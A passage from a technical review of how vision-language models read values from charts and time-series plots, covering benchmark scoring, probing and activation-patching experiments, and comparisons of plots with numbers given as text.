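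Berkane and Majumder designed a score for EpiCurveBench that allows for such shifts. It compares the extracted values $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with the true values $t_1, \dots, t_N$ in order, and finds the cheapest way to line them up. At each step it can match two values or skip one in either series:

$$C(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} C(i-1,\,j-1) + D(p_i, t_j) & \text{match} \\ C(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{skip an extracted value} \\ C(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{skip a true value} \end{cases}$$

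The cost $D$ of a match is the difference between the two values divided by the range of the value axis. If that is more than 1%, the cost rises to 1, the same as for a skipped value. The score is

$$1 - \frac{C(M,N)}{\text{matches} + \text{skipped values}}$$

If a model shifts a series of 41 daily counts by one day, it loses one count at the end and adds a false one at the start. That leaves 40 matches and 2 skipped values, for a score of 1 − 2/42 = 95.2%. GPT-5.2's shifted curve got the same score.

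EpiCurveBench contains 1,000 real epidemic curves with a median of 156 data points each, and models read them much less accurately than the charts in older tests. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.3%, GPT-5.2 43.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 42.0% and Qwen3-VL 27.5%. The same four models got RMS scores of 87% to 90% on ChartQA, but 18% to 23% on these curves. On the 100 hand-digitised curves, agreement between two annotators was 90.9%, while Gemini scored 56.9%.

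The choice of score also changed the winner, since Claude Opus 4.5 came first under RMS. When Berkane and Majumder instead varied the tolerance within their own score, Gemini stayed ahead at every setting, but its score rose from 32.1% with a tolerance of 0.1% of the axis range to 75.7% with 10%. Even at the loosest setting, the score was almost a quarter below the maximum, largely because models also left out data points.

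A curve that is off by a day is still useful for many purposes, such as estimating the total number of cases. Across thousands of extracted series, higher scores also correlated with smaller errors in the total and in the position of the peak. But the score does not depend on the dates. If a model extracted every value in the right order but labelled each one a month late, it would score 100%, and anyone who looked up the date of the peak in its table would be wrong by a month.

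## Experiments inside the model: where the precision is lost

A wrong value in an extracted table doesn't reveal where inside the model the error arose. Suppose a point lies at 72 and the model answers 68. There are three possible causes:

1. The vision encoder never recorded the point's position accurately.
2. The encoder recorded the position, but not in a form that reaches the language part and that it can use.
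3. The language part received the position and mishandled it, for example by applying the wrong scale.

To tell these apart, researchers have to examine a model's internal vectors, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

### Two ways to look inside

A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a known quantity from a model's internal vectors. If $h$ is such a vector, the probe's estimate is

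$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on charts whose values they know, without changing the model, and then test the probe on new charts. When the answer is one of a few options, such as a whole number from 1 to 8, the probe computes a score for each option and picks the one with the highest score.

Probes at successive points in the model can narrow down the cause. If a probe fails on the encoder's vectors, the encoder may not have recorded the position, or may have recorded it in a form too complicated for a linear formula to recover. If a probe succeeds in the encoder but fails in the language part, the second cause is more likely. If it succeeds in both and the answer is still wrong, the third cause is more likely.

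A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The probe was trained on many correct answers to exactly this question, which the model may never have seen. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on twelve benchmarks and found that the evidence for the correct answer was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers.

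Activation patching tests which of a model's internal vectors affect its answer. Researchers run the model on two charts that differ in one respect, such as a bar at 20 in one and at 25 in the other. They then run the model on the second chart again, but replace some of its internal vectors with the corresponding ones from the first run. If the answer changes from 25 to 20, the copied vectors contain information about the bar's height that affects the answer, though other vectors may contain it too.

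Researchers can also use the two methods to check each other. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board and used a probe to find the image tokens that contained a black stone. When they masked between one and five of those tokens, the model's count fell by exactly the number masked, so in this case the model did use the information the probe had found.

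### What the encoder records

Tartaglini and colleagues built the FUGU test to separate the three causes. It has 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, and each point in a plot has its own combination of colour and shape. Its 3,968 questions are about the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the point with the highest or lowest value on an axis, and the average position. When asked for the position of a point, LLaVA-OneVision was right 42% of the time, LLaMA-3.2 64% and InternVL3 92%.

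The researchers then trained probes to find the same positions from the encoder's vectors. They trained the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others, whose points lay at combinations of coordinates absent from the training set. In all three models, the probes got every position right.

So for these plots, the encoder wasn't the cause. But the probes had an easy task, because every coordinate was a whole number from 1 to 8. LLaMA-3.2 divides the image into 40 by 40 patches, so neighbouring whole numbers are probably about four patches apart. Each probe received the vectors of all the patches in a fixed order, about two million numbers per plot. It could recover the coordinates from which patches contained the marker, without any information about the marker's position within a patch.

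Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on BlindTest images, a task that required finer detail. They averaged the vectors of all patches into one, so the probes couldn't rely on a patch's location. The probes were still at least 99.5% accurate at telling whether two circles touched and how many times two lines crossed. The models themselves scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, which is close to guessing. The probes did equally well on vectors from before and after the adapter, so the adapter hadn't destroyed the information either.

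A probe trained only on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped also worked on wider spacings, but one trained on wider spacings did poorly on the close ones. However, these probes only had to choose between two or three answers, and detecting a gap is easier than measuring its width.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) judged the encoder less favourably in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*. They studied CLIP, which many open models use. They first tested whether it could pick the true caption for a chart from several options. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, it scored 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

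CLIP's encoder must nevertheless have recorded much of the information in the charts. When the researchers trained a LLaVA model on 250,000 chart examples while keeping its CLIP encoder unchanged, the model's FigureQA score rose from 51.2% to 78.4%. With a randomly initialised encoder, the training failed. Matching captions relies on a simple similarity calculation, which, like a linear probe, can miss information in a more complicated form.

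The researchers also made an improved version of CLIP by training it on about 8 million examples, most of them from charts, together with false captions that it had to reject. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with each encoder. They kept the encoder fixed while training the language part on charts.

| Test | Before chart training | After chart training, original CLIP | After chart training, improved CLIP |
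|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA (yes or no) | 51.2% | 78.4% | 86.2% |
| DVQA, easy version | 25.8% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| PlotQA (numbers within 5%) | 12.6% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| ChartBench, numerical questions (within 5%) | 9.7% | 26.4% | 27.1% |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that training the language part helped much more than improving the encoder did. This suggests that the encoder was the smaller of the two problems, although they conclude that it remains a critical bottleneck. When they trained on up to 800,000 PlotQA questions, the improved encoder's lead shrank from more than four points early on to about one.

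The two tests that depend most on numerical values gained least from the better encoder, and most answers to them remained wrong. The false captions may be one reason. Those for PlotQA had values that were off by 5% to 80%, such as 40.6% instead of 76.3% for the share of children in Malawi with anaemia, and an encoder can reject most of these without measuring precisely. The study covers only one version of CLIP, so other encoders may record values better or worse.

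### Whether the language part receives it

Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the errors on FUGU mainly to the handoff between the encoder and the language part, a conclusion they repeated at a conference in May 2026. Their evidence is that probes did worse in the language part than in the encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and didn't recover. In LLaMA-3.2, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level. In InternVL3, the model that read positions best, accuracy stayed fairly high.

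This comparison is uneven, though, because the probes received the vectors of every image patch in the encoder but only those of the prompt's words in the language part. The position may still have been present in the language part's image tokens, which the probes did not receive.

The patching experiments by Niu and colleagues suggest this is a real possibility. They patched the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, both after the adapter and at each layer of the language model. In one experiment, they made a bar taller or shorter by one tick and copied vectors from the run on the original chart into the run on the altered one.

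To measure the effect, they compared the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the bar was originally at 20 and is at 25 in the altered chart, let $M$ be the log-probability of "20" minus that of "25". The restoration is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}$$

An $R$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an $R$ of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if $M$ is 6 for the original chart, −6 for the altered chart and 4.8 after patching, then $R$ = 10.8/12 = 0.9.

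Copying the tokens around the changed top of the bar gave an average restoration of 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Copying the tokens of the unchanged body gave only 0.33 and 0.49, even though the body covered at least twice as many tokens. So the models mainly used the part of the image that shows where the bar ends.

The body's effect is still surprisingly large, given that nearly all its pixels were the same in both charts. The encoder must have spread some information about the height to patches further down the bar. Tartaglini and colleagues saw a similar spread when they patched the encoders. Swapping only the vectors at the data points always switched the answer at the first layer, but it worked less often at deeper layers because more of the information was elsewhere.

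In the language part of the model, the bar's image tokens kept their influence through many layers. In Qwen, the effect of patching them did not fall to half its initial size until about 60% of the way through the layers, and the effect of patching the axis labels did not do so until about 80%. A probe applied only to the prompt's words could therefore miss this information in most layers.

Information from the legend moved in earlier layers. Niu and colleagues swapped two legend entries and then restored the legend's original vectors in an early layer. Restoration was 0.97 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, but it fell to 0.54 and 0.70 when they also reset the vectors of the series name in the question at a deeper layer. Resetting the category name instead had almost no effect. The models apparently use the legend early to attach a colour to the series name, while the height and the scale stay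 in the image tokens for longer.

Another experiment tested whether the models can combine a bar's height with the axis scale. It used three charts. In the first, the bar is at 20. In the second, the bar is one tick higher, at 25. In the third, the bar is as tall as in the first, but the axis labels are doubled, so its value is 40. The researchers ran the models on the first chart, but replaced the bar's vectors with those from the second chart and the axis vectors with those from the third. The correct reading is then 50, which is not the bar's value in any of the three charts.

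Of the four candidate answers (20, 25, 40 and 50 in this example), the combined value became the most probable in 99.6% of cases for InternVL and 90.8% for Qwen. Qwen also reached 99.6% when both sets of vectors came from one chart that showed the combined value. The language part therefore does something similar to interpolation, by applying a scale to a height it receives separately.

These results come only from successful readings. Of 10,000 sets of four charts, the researchers kept the 4,903 for which both models had read all four correctly, and tested 500 of those. A handoff that works in these cases may fail in the others.

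A plausible reason the language part might fail is that it receives the image tokens as one long sequence, so their two-dimensional arrangement isn't explicit. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, found that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 rebuild an approximate grid from weak traces of position in the tokens. The encoder probes in FUGU received the patches in a fixed arrangement, which is another advantage they had over the language part. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, report that the signals marking each token's position become less reliable in high-resolution images.

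### What the language part does with a position

If the language part can't obtain accurate positions, giving it the correct ones should help. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by having the models answer from a list of coordinates, either one the models had produced themselves or a correct one. In one example, the question is which of eight points has the smallest x-value. The model's own list misplaces three points, including a blue triangle listed at x = 1 instead of 2, which creates a false tie with the blue square.

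Correct coordinates substantially improved the results of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision. The models' own coordinate lists helped little or made the answers worse. InternVL3's results changed little because its own lists were already almost perfect.

Even when given the correct coordinates, none of the models got everything right. LLaMA-3.2 didn't improve at all on distances. It used the right formula, but its answers were often off by one unit, probably because it made mistakes with the squares and square roots. A better view of the chart wouldn't fix these arithmetic errors, which occur in the language part of the model.

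On plots with 16 to 128 points, giving the models the correct coordinates made all three perform worse. The tasks were to judge a correlation, assign a point to a cluster, identify the type of function or find an outlier. The models never listed coordinates unprompted on these tasks, so they may have relied on the overall shape of the cloud of points, which is hard to recognise in a long list of numbers.

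Tartaglini and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples of all these tasks. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 78% for LLaMA-3.2, from 59% to 78% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67% to 86% for InternVL3. Because none came close to 100%, the researchers suspect a basic limitation of the architecture.

The results for single positions don't support that explanation well. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-OneVision got 88% of positions right, up from 42%, while LLaMA-3.2 got 92% and InternVL3 99%. Many of the remaining errors were in other tasks, with LLaVA-OneVision getting only 36% of distances right and LLaMA-3.2 only 51% of average positions. All three models scored 98% to 99% on their training examples, so they had partly memorised those instead of learning a general method. GPT-5 got every position right without fine-tuning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6%, though their architectures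 may differ from those of the open models.

The language part also has to apply the right scale, and the models Niu and colleagues tested failed most often at this step. When the researchers doubled the axis labels, Qwen read both versions of the chart correctly in 72% of pairs and InternVL in 85%. When they changed the bar's height or swapped legend entries or category labels, both models did so in about 95%. No one patched the failed cases to see whether the models misread the new labels or combined them wrongly with the height.

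In another experiment, a correct answer seems to be lost late in the language part. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a short sloping line and a column of 11 dots some distance away, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The answer is the top dot, but people's average choice fell between the fourth and fifth dots. GPT-5.5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen2.5-VL models made the same kind of mistake.

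In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on the encoder located the right dot to within 0.6 dots on average across a set of similar images. The model's own answers, counted from the top, were off by 4.2. The researchers also converted the vectors at each layer of the language part into predictions of the next token. The correct digit, 1, was briefly the most probable around the middle layers, but 5 replaced it in later layers. Asking the model to ignore its prior knowledge and rely on the geometry made no difference.

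The encoder result is convincing, but the results from the middle layers are harder to interpret. All the answers concern a single image whose correct answer is 1, and the model may favour "1" at that stage for reasons unrelated to the line. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with images where the correct dot is in the middle of the column.

### Detail between the ticks

Every position in FUGU lies exactly on a tick, so the probes' perfect scores can't show whether an encoder distinguishes 5.2 from 5.4. Watanabe's probe doesn't show this either, because its average error was more than half the distance between two dots.

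The best evidence that the models can preserve finer detail is still their 97% accuracy on Niu's unmodified bars, where the ticks were 5 or 10 units apart. But the patching experiments moved the bars by a full tick, so they don't show where the models represent this detail or where it gets lost on harder charts.

Work on angles suggests that more than one of the three causes is involved when a task requires high precision. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested how well models judge the rotation of an object. For coarse categories of angle, probes on the last layer of the language part beat the models' own answers by 17 to 19 points, so the models left available information unused. For exact angles, the probes and the models both did poorly and were within 1.4 points of each other, which means that little precise information remained by that layer.

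In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, Shkolnikov (2026) measured a continuous quantity, the angles of finger joints in photographs. The best probe had an average error of 6.1°, while the best written answers from a model without further training were off by 20.0°. Shkolnikov concludes that models encode the geometry but can't express it in text.

The gap between the probe's error and that of the written answers exaggerates how much information the model encoded but failed to report. The probe explained only about 55% of the variation in the angles, so its typical error was about a third smaller than that of always answering with the average angle. Always giving the average would therefore produce an error of about 9°, less than half the 20° error of the written answers. Much of that 20° must come from the model having no information about the usual range of the angles, which the probe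 had learned from 6,400 labelled images.

Gemma 3 learned to use the image when Shkolnikov trained it on 2,000 photographs. Its written answers were then off by 6.5° and explained 40% of the variation, compared with 51% for a probe on the same model. This suggests that training can fix much of the problem in the language part of the model, but that the vectors contain only a rough record of the angles.

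The same approach would work for charts. Researchers could train probes to locate the top of a bar to a fraction of a tick, using the encoder's vectors, the adapter's output and the image tokens at each language layer. The charts would need to include some that the model misreads. If the probes stayed accurate through the last layer on those charts, the fault would lie in how the language part turns a position into a number. If probes on the encoder's vectors already had errors as large as the model's, changing the language part alone would probably not make the readings more precise.

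## The same data shown as a plot and given as numbers

Because a model may lose precision between the image and its answer, several research teams have tested whether it does better with the numbers in the prompt than with a plot of the same data. The numbers helped less than one might expect, and on many questions models did better with the plot.

*Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called VisualTimeAnomaly, built mostly from sine and cosine waves with added noise. Some series of 400 values contain single points that stand out, and others contain an abnormal stretch of 20 values. In the remaining tests, the model must identify which of 20 series, each with 200 values, has a different shape, such as a square wave among smooth ones. About 5% of the data is anomalous in every case. The paper tests eight models from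 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B, on 100 plots for each type of anomaly.

The score is an F1 from 0 to 100, which combines precision (the share of reported anomalies that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the model reports). The best score from plots was 4.1 for single points, 50.3 for abnormal stretches and 63.4 for whole series.

Xu and colleagues also gave the models the same values as text. The table shows average scores for one type of anomaly from each group.

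| Anomaly | Plot | Numbers as text |
|---|---|---|
| Single points | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Abnormal stretches | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| Whole series | 51.2 | 3.7 |

The models did better with text than with plots on single points, but much worse on the rest. Conventional detection algorithms, which calculate with the stored values, averaged 38.9 on single points, beating the models by a wide margin.

Whole series were probably the easiest to judge from a plot because the model only has to detect that one small plot looks different from its neighbours, without reading an axis. This works as long as each plot is large enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 with 4 series in an image but only 33.2 with 36. When Xu and colleagues divided 100 series among five images, it scored 59.9.

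### What the scores for single points mean

The gap between 2.6 and 5.9 matters little, because a model could score as much without looking at the data. Reporting 20 of the 400 positions at random would give a precision and recall of about 5% each, for an F1 of about 5. Reporting all 400 would give a precision of 5% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 9.5. The models therefore failed at this task even when they had the exact digits.

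The figure of 38.9 is also an F1 score for single points, but it is harder to interpret because it is an average that depends on which algorithms are included. Xu and colleagues tested five. Isolation forest scored 62.1, a one-class support vector machine 18.0, and three neural networks between 7.1 and 10.1. All five average 21.4. Isolation forest and the support vector machine alone average 40.1, which is closer to 38.9, so the published figure probably leaves out the neural networks.

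The choice of algorithm matters. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random places and flags the values that end up alone after only a few splits. It found 97.7% of the anomalous points, although more than half of its alarms were false. TranAD, one of the neural networks, found 97.9%, but only 5.3% of its alarms were correct, about the same as if it had flagged every point.

The models' low scores from plots may partly reflect difficulty naming exact positions, so they don't prove that the models failed to see the spikes. The prompt asked for the horizontal coordinate of each anomalous point, and Xu and colleagues describe no tolerance for near misses. If there was none, a model that saw a spike at 137 but answered 136 would get no credit. Even on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, neighbouring points would be only 2.5 pixels apart. Small errors matter less for an abnormal stretch, because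 an answer that is off by one position still overlaps most of it.

The contrast with the algorithms is still instructive. Xu and colleagues define a single-point anomaly as a value $x_t$ that differs from its expected value $\hat{x}_t$ by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$|x_t - \hat{x}_t| > \delta$$

The expected value is the average of the whole series or of the neighbouring values. A few lines of code can compute that average, subtract it from each value and list the positions where the difference is too large. A model that receives the series as text has the same information, but it has to estimate the average, compare 400 values with it and keep count of the positions while predicting tokens. Xu and colleagues responded by building TSAD-Agents, a system that lets a model pass such tasks to a detection algorithm.

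Algorithms have weaknesses too. When Xu and colleagues removed a quarter of the data points, the algorithms' average on single points fell from 38.9 to 20.6, while the models' scores from plots hardly changed. On abnormal stretches, where the models had scored higher, their average stayed at 27.4. But some of the algorithms couldn't handle gaps, so Xu and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the series, which creates a sudden dip if the gap is in the middle of a wave's peak. Interpolating between the neighbouring values would probably have lowered the algorithms' scores less.

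### Tests in which plots did better

*A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers*, by Liu, Liu and Prakash (2024), makes a strong case for giving models plots instead of numbers. Their benchmark, TimerBed, has six classification tasks with real data, such as recognising right whale calls in underwater recordings and diagnosing heart rhythms. When given the data as text, GPT-4o and three other models did about as well as random guessing. Asking them to reason step by step helped slightly, but adding solved examples often made the results worse. Plots improved accuracy by 140% on average and used 99% fewer tokens.

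Plots don't account for all of that improvement, because the method also had a model first plan how to draw the data and what to look for, and the prompt could include solved examples as plots. Some plots also contain the result of a calculation. For example, a whale's call rises in pitch, which appears as a rising trend in a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Software has to compute the spectrogram from the recording, and a language model can't easily do that from a list of samples without running code.

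Plots also beat text in *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, a 2024 study from Google by Daswani and colleagues.

The advantage was smaller when Gwiazda and colleagues changed only the form of the data. They reused the 197 heart-rhythm questions from their resolution test and supplied each recording either as a plot or as a list of values rounded to three decimals.

| Model | Plot | Numbers as text |
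|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 41.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so only Gemma's difference is large enough to suggest a real advantage. The plots had a resolution of 50 dots per inch, and at 25 dots per inch GPT-4o did worse from the plots than from the numbers. Gwiazda and colleagues also report a small advantage for plots with o3-mini, but that result is doubtful because *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes o3-mini as a text-only model.

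GPT-4o answered some questions correctly only from the plot and others only from the numbers. One question asked it to compare the width of two heartbeats. It correctly said that beat A was narrower when shown the plot, but when given the numbers, it mistook large voltage spikes for a wide beat and gave the opposite answer. On another question, it identified a conduction problem correctly from the numbers but not from the plot. Gwiazda and colleagues think it succeeded with the numbers because the question involved only one channel of the recording. But GPT-4o never stated a measured width in its explanation, and with four options, it may have guessed correctly.

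In CaTS-Bench, Zhou and colleagues tested a more basic skill, the ability to find the value at a given time. In the text version, the model gets a list of values, the time of the first one and the time in question. It must work out how many steps separate the two times and count that far along the list. In the plot version, only the starting time has a label. The table gives the accuracy on 75 multiple-choice questions about series of six values.

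| Model | Plot | Numbers as text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.7% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.3% | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 58.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama 90B | 44.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| InternVL3 38B | 46.7% | 33.3% | 76.0% |
| InternVL3 14B | 60.0% | 50.7% | 74.7% |

Seven of the eight models did better with the plot than with the text and none did worse, so the plot's advantage is probably real. GPT-5.1 got 9 more questions right from the plot, a difference that could be chance if considered alone.

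These scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions, because Zhou and colleagues removed every question that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. If Qwen saw the data mainly as text, the remaining questions would also be unusually hard in text form.

Whether models do better with a plot or with the numbers as text depends on the question. *TSRouter* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared average accuracy across several models on 15 kinds of question. Plots did best on three of the four kinds that test perception, and text did best on predicting future values. On questions that required reasoning or a decision, neither form was consistently better.

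Yu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose both a model and a form of input for each question, based on the question's wording and a short statistical summary of the series. With this router, 51.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 39.1% for always using the largest vision-language model and 35.6% for always using the largest text model. The best of the other routers they tested reached 44.1%. Some of the improvement comes from picking a better model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the form of the data.

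### Why lists of numbers are hard to use

Data written out as numbers can be too long for a model's input. In TimerBed, each time step usually took more than 12 tokens, and a single whale recording took up to 60,000. A model with room for 128,000 tokens could therefore fit only one solved example alongside the question, too few to show both of the task's possible answers.

The week of sensor readings from the earlier resolution example has the same problem. At 12 tokens per reading, its 10,080 readings would need about 121,000 tokens as numbers, while the plot fits into 900 of Claude's image tokens. The plot uses fewer tokens partly because it omits the order of the readings within each pixel column.

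A long list also makes the shape of the data harder to see. A dip and the recovery after it are next to each other on a plot, but hundreds of tokens can separate them in text, so the model has to infer the shape from individual values. The distances are even greater with several series. If the prompt lists 20 series of 200 values one after another, at 12 tokens per value, about 2,400 tokens separate readings from the same moment in two neighbouring series. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to notice simultaneous changes, such as the movements along three axes that distinguish walking from climbing stairs.

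Long lists of numbers can even stop a model from giving a usable answer. Xu and colleagues found that some models, when asked which series were abnormal, counted upwards ("0, 1, 2, ...") far beyond the number of series. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made up answers for all 100 samples when given text, but for none when given plots. Qwen2-VL-72B did so for 13 samples with text and none with plots. The smallest LLaVA-NeXT model still made up answers for 76 samples when given plots.

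But GPT-5.1 found the right value in a list of six numbers less than half the time, which length can't explain. The difficulty is keeping track of positions. A program can fetch the fourth value directly, whereas a language model has to match a date to a place in the list and then count. Zhou and colleagues found that in longer series, accuracy fell to between 20% and 35%, close to guessing, and most models did worse the later the requested time was.

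In *LLaTiSA*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they asked models for the positions of the highest and lowest values in real series. Given a plain list of numbers, GPT-4o located both correctly 47.4% of the time and at least one 69.8% of the time.

Another possible problem is how language models split numbers into tokens. A model may receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last pieces as whole numbers, it will wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger. Xu and colleagues blame such mistakes for the low scores on single points. They might contribute to the low scores from text, but they can't explain those from plots, where the model has no decimals to compare.

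By 2024, models already seem to have rarely made mistakes when comparing numbers in short lists. Finding the maximum of a series requires comparing its values, and in Zhou and colleagues' captioning test, 99.8% of the maxima that GPT-4o stated were correct to within 5%. Giving 9.11 as the maximum instead of 9.9 would have counted as an error, because the two differ by 8%. The prompts also contained a plot, but removing it changed the captions of several open models very little.

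So by late 2025, when GPT-5.1 came out, matching values to times seems to have been a bigger weakness than comparing decimals. None of these comparisons covers the leading models of late 2026, in which this weakness may be smaller.

### Giving a model both forms

In a test of eight models, five did worse when given both the plot and the data as text than with the plot alone, even though the text contains the exact values. The two InternVL3 models did at least as well with both as with either one. The 38-billion-parameter version found the right value 76.0% of the time with both, compared with 46.7% from the plot alone and 33.3% from the text alone.

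Ding and colleagues found that the result depends on the task and on how the prompt presents the numbers. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy at locating the highest and lowest values and on 500 questions about local patterns.

| Input | Locating both extremes | Local patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as text | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| Plot | not tested | 72.2% |
| Plot and numbers | 17.4% | 65.8% |
| Plot and numbers with position labels | 54.2% | 65.8% |
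| Plot and a picture of the number table | 2.4% | 65.4% |

Adding numbers to the plot lowered accuracy on local patterns by more than six points. But in locating the extremes, it was the plot that seems to have lowered accuracy. GPT-4o did much worse with the plot and unlabelled numbers than with the numbers alone.

One explanation would cover both results. Suppose a model that gets two forms follows the text on a share $w$ of the questions and the plot on the rest. Its accuracy is then a weighted average:

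$$a_{\text{both}} = w\,a_{\text{text}} + (1 - w)\,a_{\text{plot}}$$

The formula's result always lies between the two separate accuracies, so adding the worse form of the data lowers the score. GPT-4o's results on local patterns fit a $w$ of about 0.26, and GPT-5.1's results on matching times fit about 0.33. For the formula to fit the results on extremes, GPT-4o would have to do very badly from the plot alone, which is plausible because naming an exact position from a plot is hard.

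Xu and colleagues also found that when models were given both the plot and the numbers, the results usually fell between those for the plot alone and those for the numbers alone. They suspect that long lists of numbers distract the models, which may be true for thousands of values but is unlikely for six.

No one has tested the weighted-average explanation directly, and it doesn't fit every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right value less often with both the plot and the numbers than with either alone, so combining them must have interfered. InternVL3's high scores suggest that it used one form to check or complete the other, as an engineer might find the peak on the plot and then look up its value in the table.

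Position labels make this kind of lookup easier. When Ding and colleagues wrote the position next to each number, GPT-4o no longer had to count. Its accuracy at locating both extremes rose from 17.4% to 54.2%, and it found at least one of them 88.6% of the time. Anyone who puts a series into a prompt can easily add these labels, though they make the list longer.

The picture of the number table also contained the position of every value, but GPT-4o could hardly use it. Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaTiSA, to work with a plot and such a picture. LLaTiSA, which is based on Qwen3-VL-8B, located both extremes 86.8% of the time and scored 75.6% on local patterns.

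When a model is given both the plot and the numbers as text, it may mostly use the text. In Zhou and colleagues' test, removing the plot changed the captions little, and the models attended mainly to titles and axis labels rather than the line. But printing the values on the plot raised the share of correct maxima by up to 31 percentage points in five open models. If the prompt also contained the numbers, an accurate caption is therefore weak evidence that a model can read the plot.

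### Having the digits and calculating with them

The results so far suggest that a model given exact numbers can still fail at simple operations on them. Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing QwenVL, a model from 2023, with and without code. They gave it the numbers and the plot, and checked the statistics in its captions. In another version, QwenVL could write a program and use its results. A statistic counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value.

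| Model | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL | 49.6% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| QwenVL with code | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o without code | 92.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

QwenVL got half of its averages wrong even with every value in its prompt. With code, the same model made almost no errors. This is the best evidence in these studies that giving a model the numbers is different from having a program calculate with them.

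A better model can close much of the gap without code, as GPT-4o did. But the series were short, averaging 27 values, and a 5% tolerance is generous when a series varies little. The test also scores only the statistics a model states, so a model can avoid errors by leaving some out.

But tools didn't always do best. TS-Skill contains 3,000 questions about synthetic series with realistic dates. Some are about patterns visible only at a certain time scale, such as a brief spike or a yearly trend. Others require finding the right moment or interval, or combining several intervals, for example to work out which day had the most traffic. The table shows multiple-choice scores on questions that need only one of these skills. Random guessing scores about 25.

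| Model | Input | Time scale | Finding the time | Combining intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Numbers | 68 | 78 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Numbers | 77 | 75 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | Numbers and plot | 80 | 84 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Numbers and plot | 81 | 87 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | Access through tools | 79 | 73 | 79 |

The models given a plot did best at finding the right time, which fits the results from CaTS-Bench. But the table compares different models, so their advantage may not come from the plot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also received both the plot and the numbers, and it scored slightly lower on this skill than the larger, text-only Qwen2.5-14B (66 against 70).

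GPT-5.4 could use tools to find peaks, extract time windows and compute basic statistics. It scored highest on combining intervals, where a program's exact counts and averages should help most, but its lead over GPT-4o was within the margin of error. It was worse at finding the right time than both models given a plot. Across all questions, including those that required several skills, it scored 72, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (78) and GPT-4o (77).

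GPT-5.4 with tools lost its lead on combining intervals when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for numbers within 5% of the correct value and times within an hour, and partial credit for somewhat larger errors. On the values, counts and times in these answers, GPT-4o scored 61 and GPT-5.4 with tools scored 50. Bias in the test is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-5.4 also generated the questions and extracted the answers for scoring, which should have helped it if anything.

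A more likely reason is that GPT-5.4 had a fixed set of tools and at most eight rounds to use them, and it had to turn each question into the right sequence of calls. For example, a statistical tool can compute the exact average between the first spike and the second drop, but only after the model has correctly identified those two events.

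## Improving readings taken from the image: training, cropping and measuring tools

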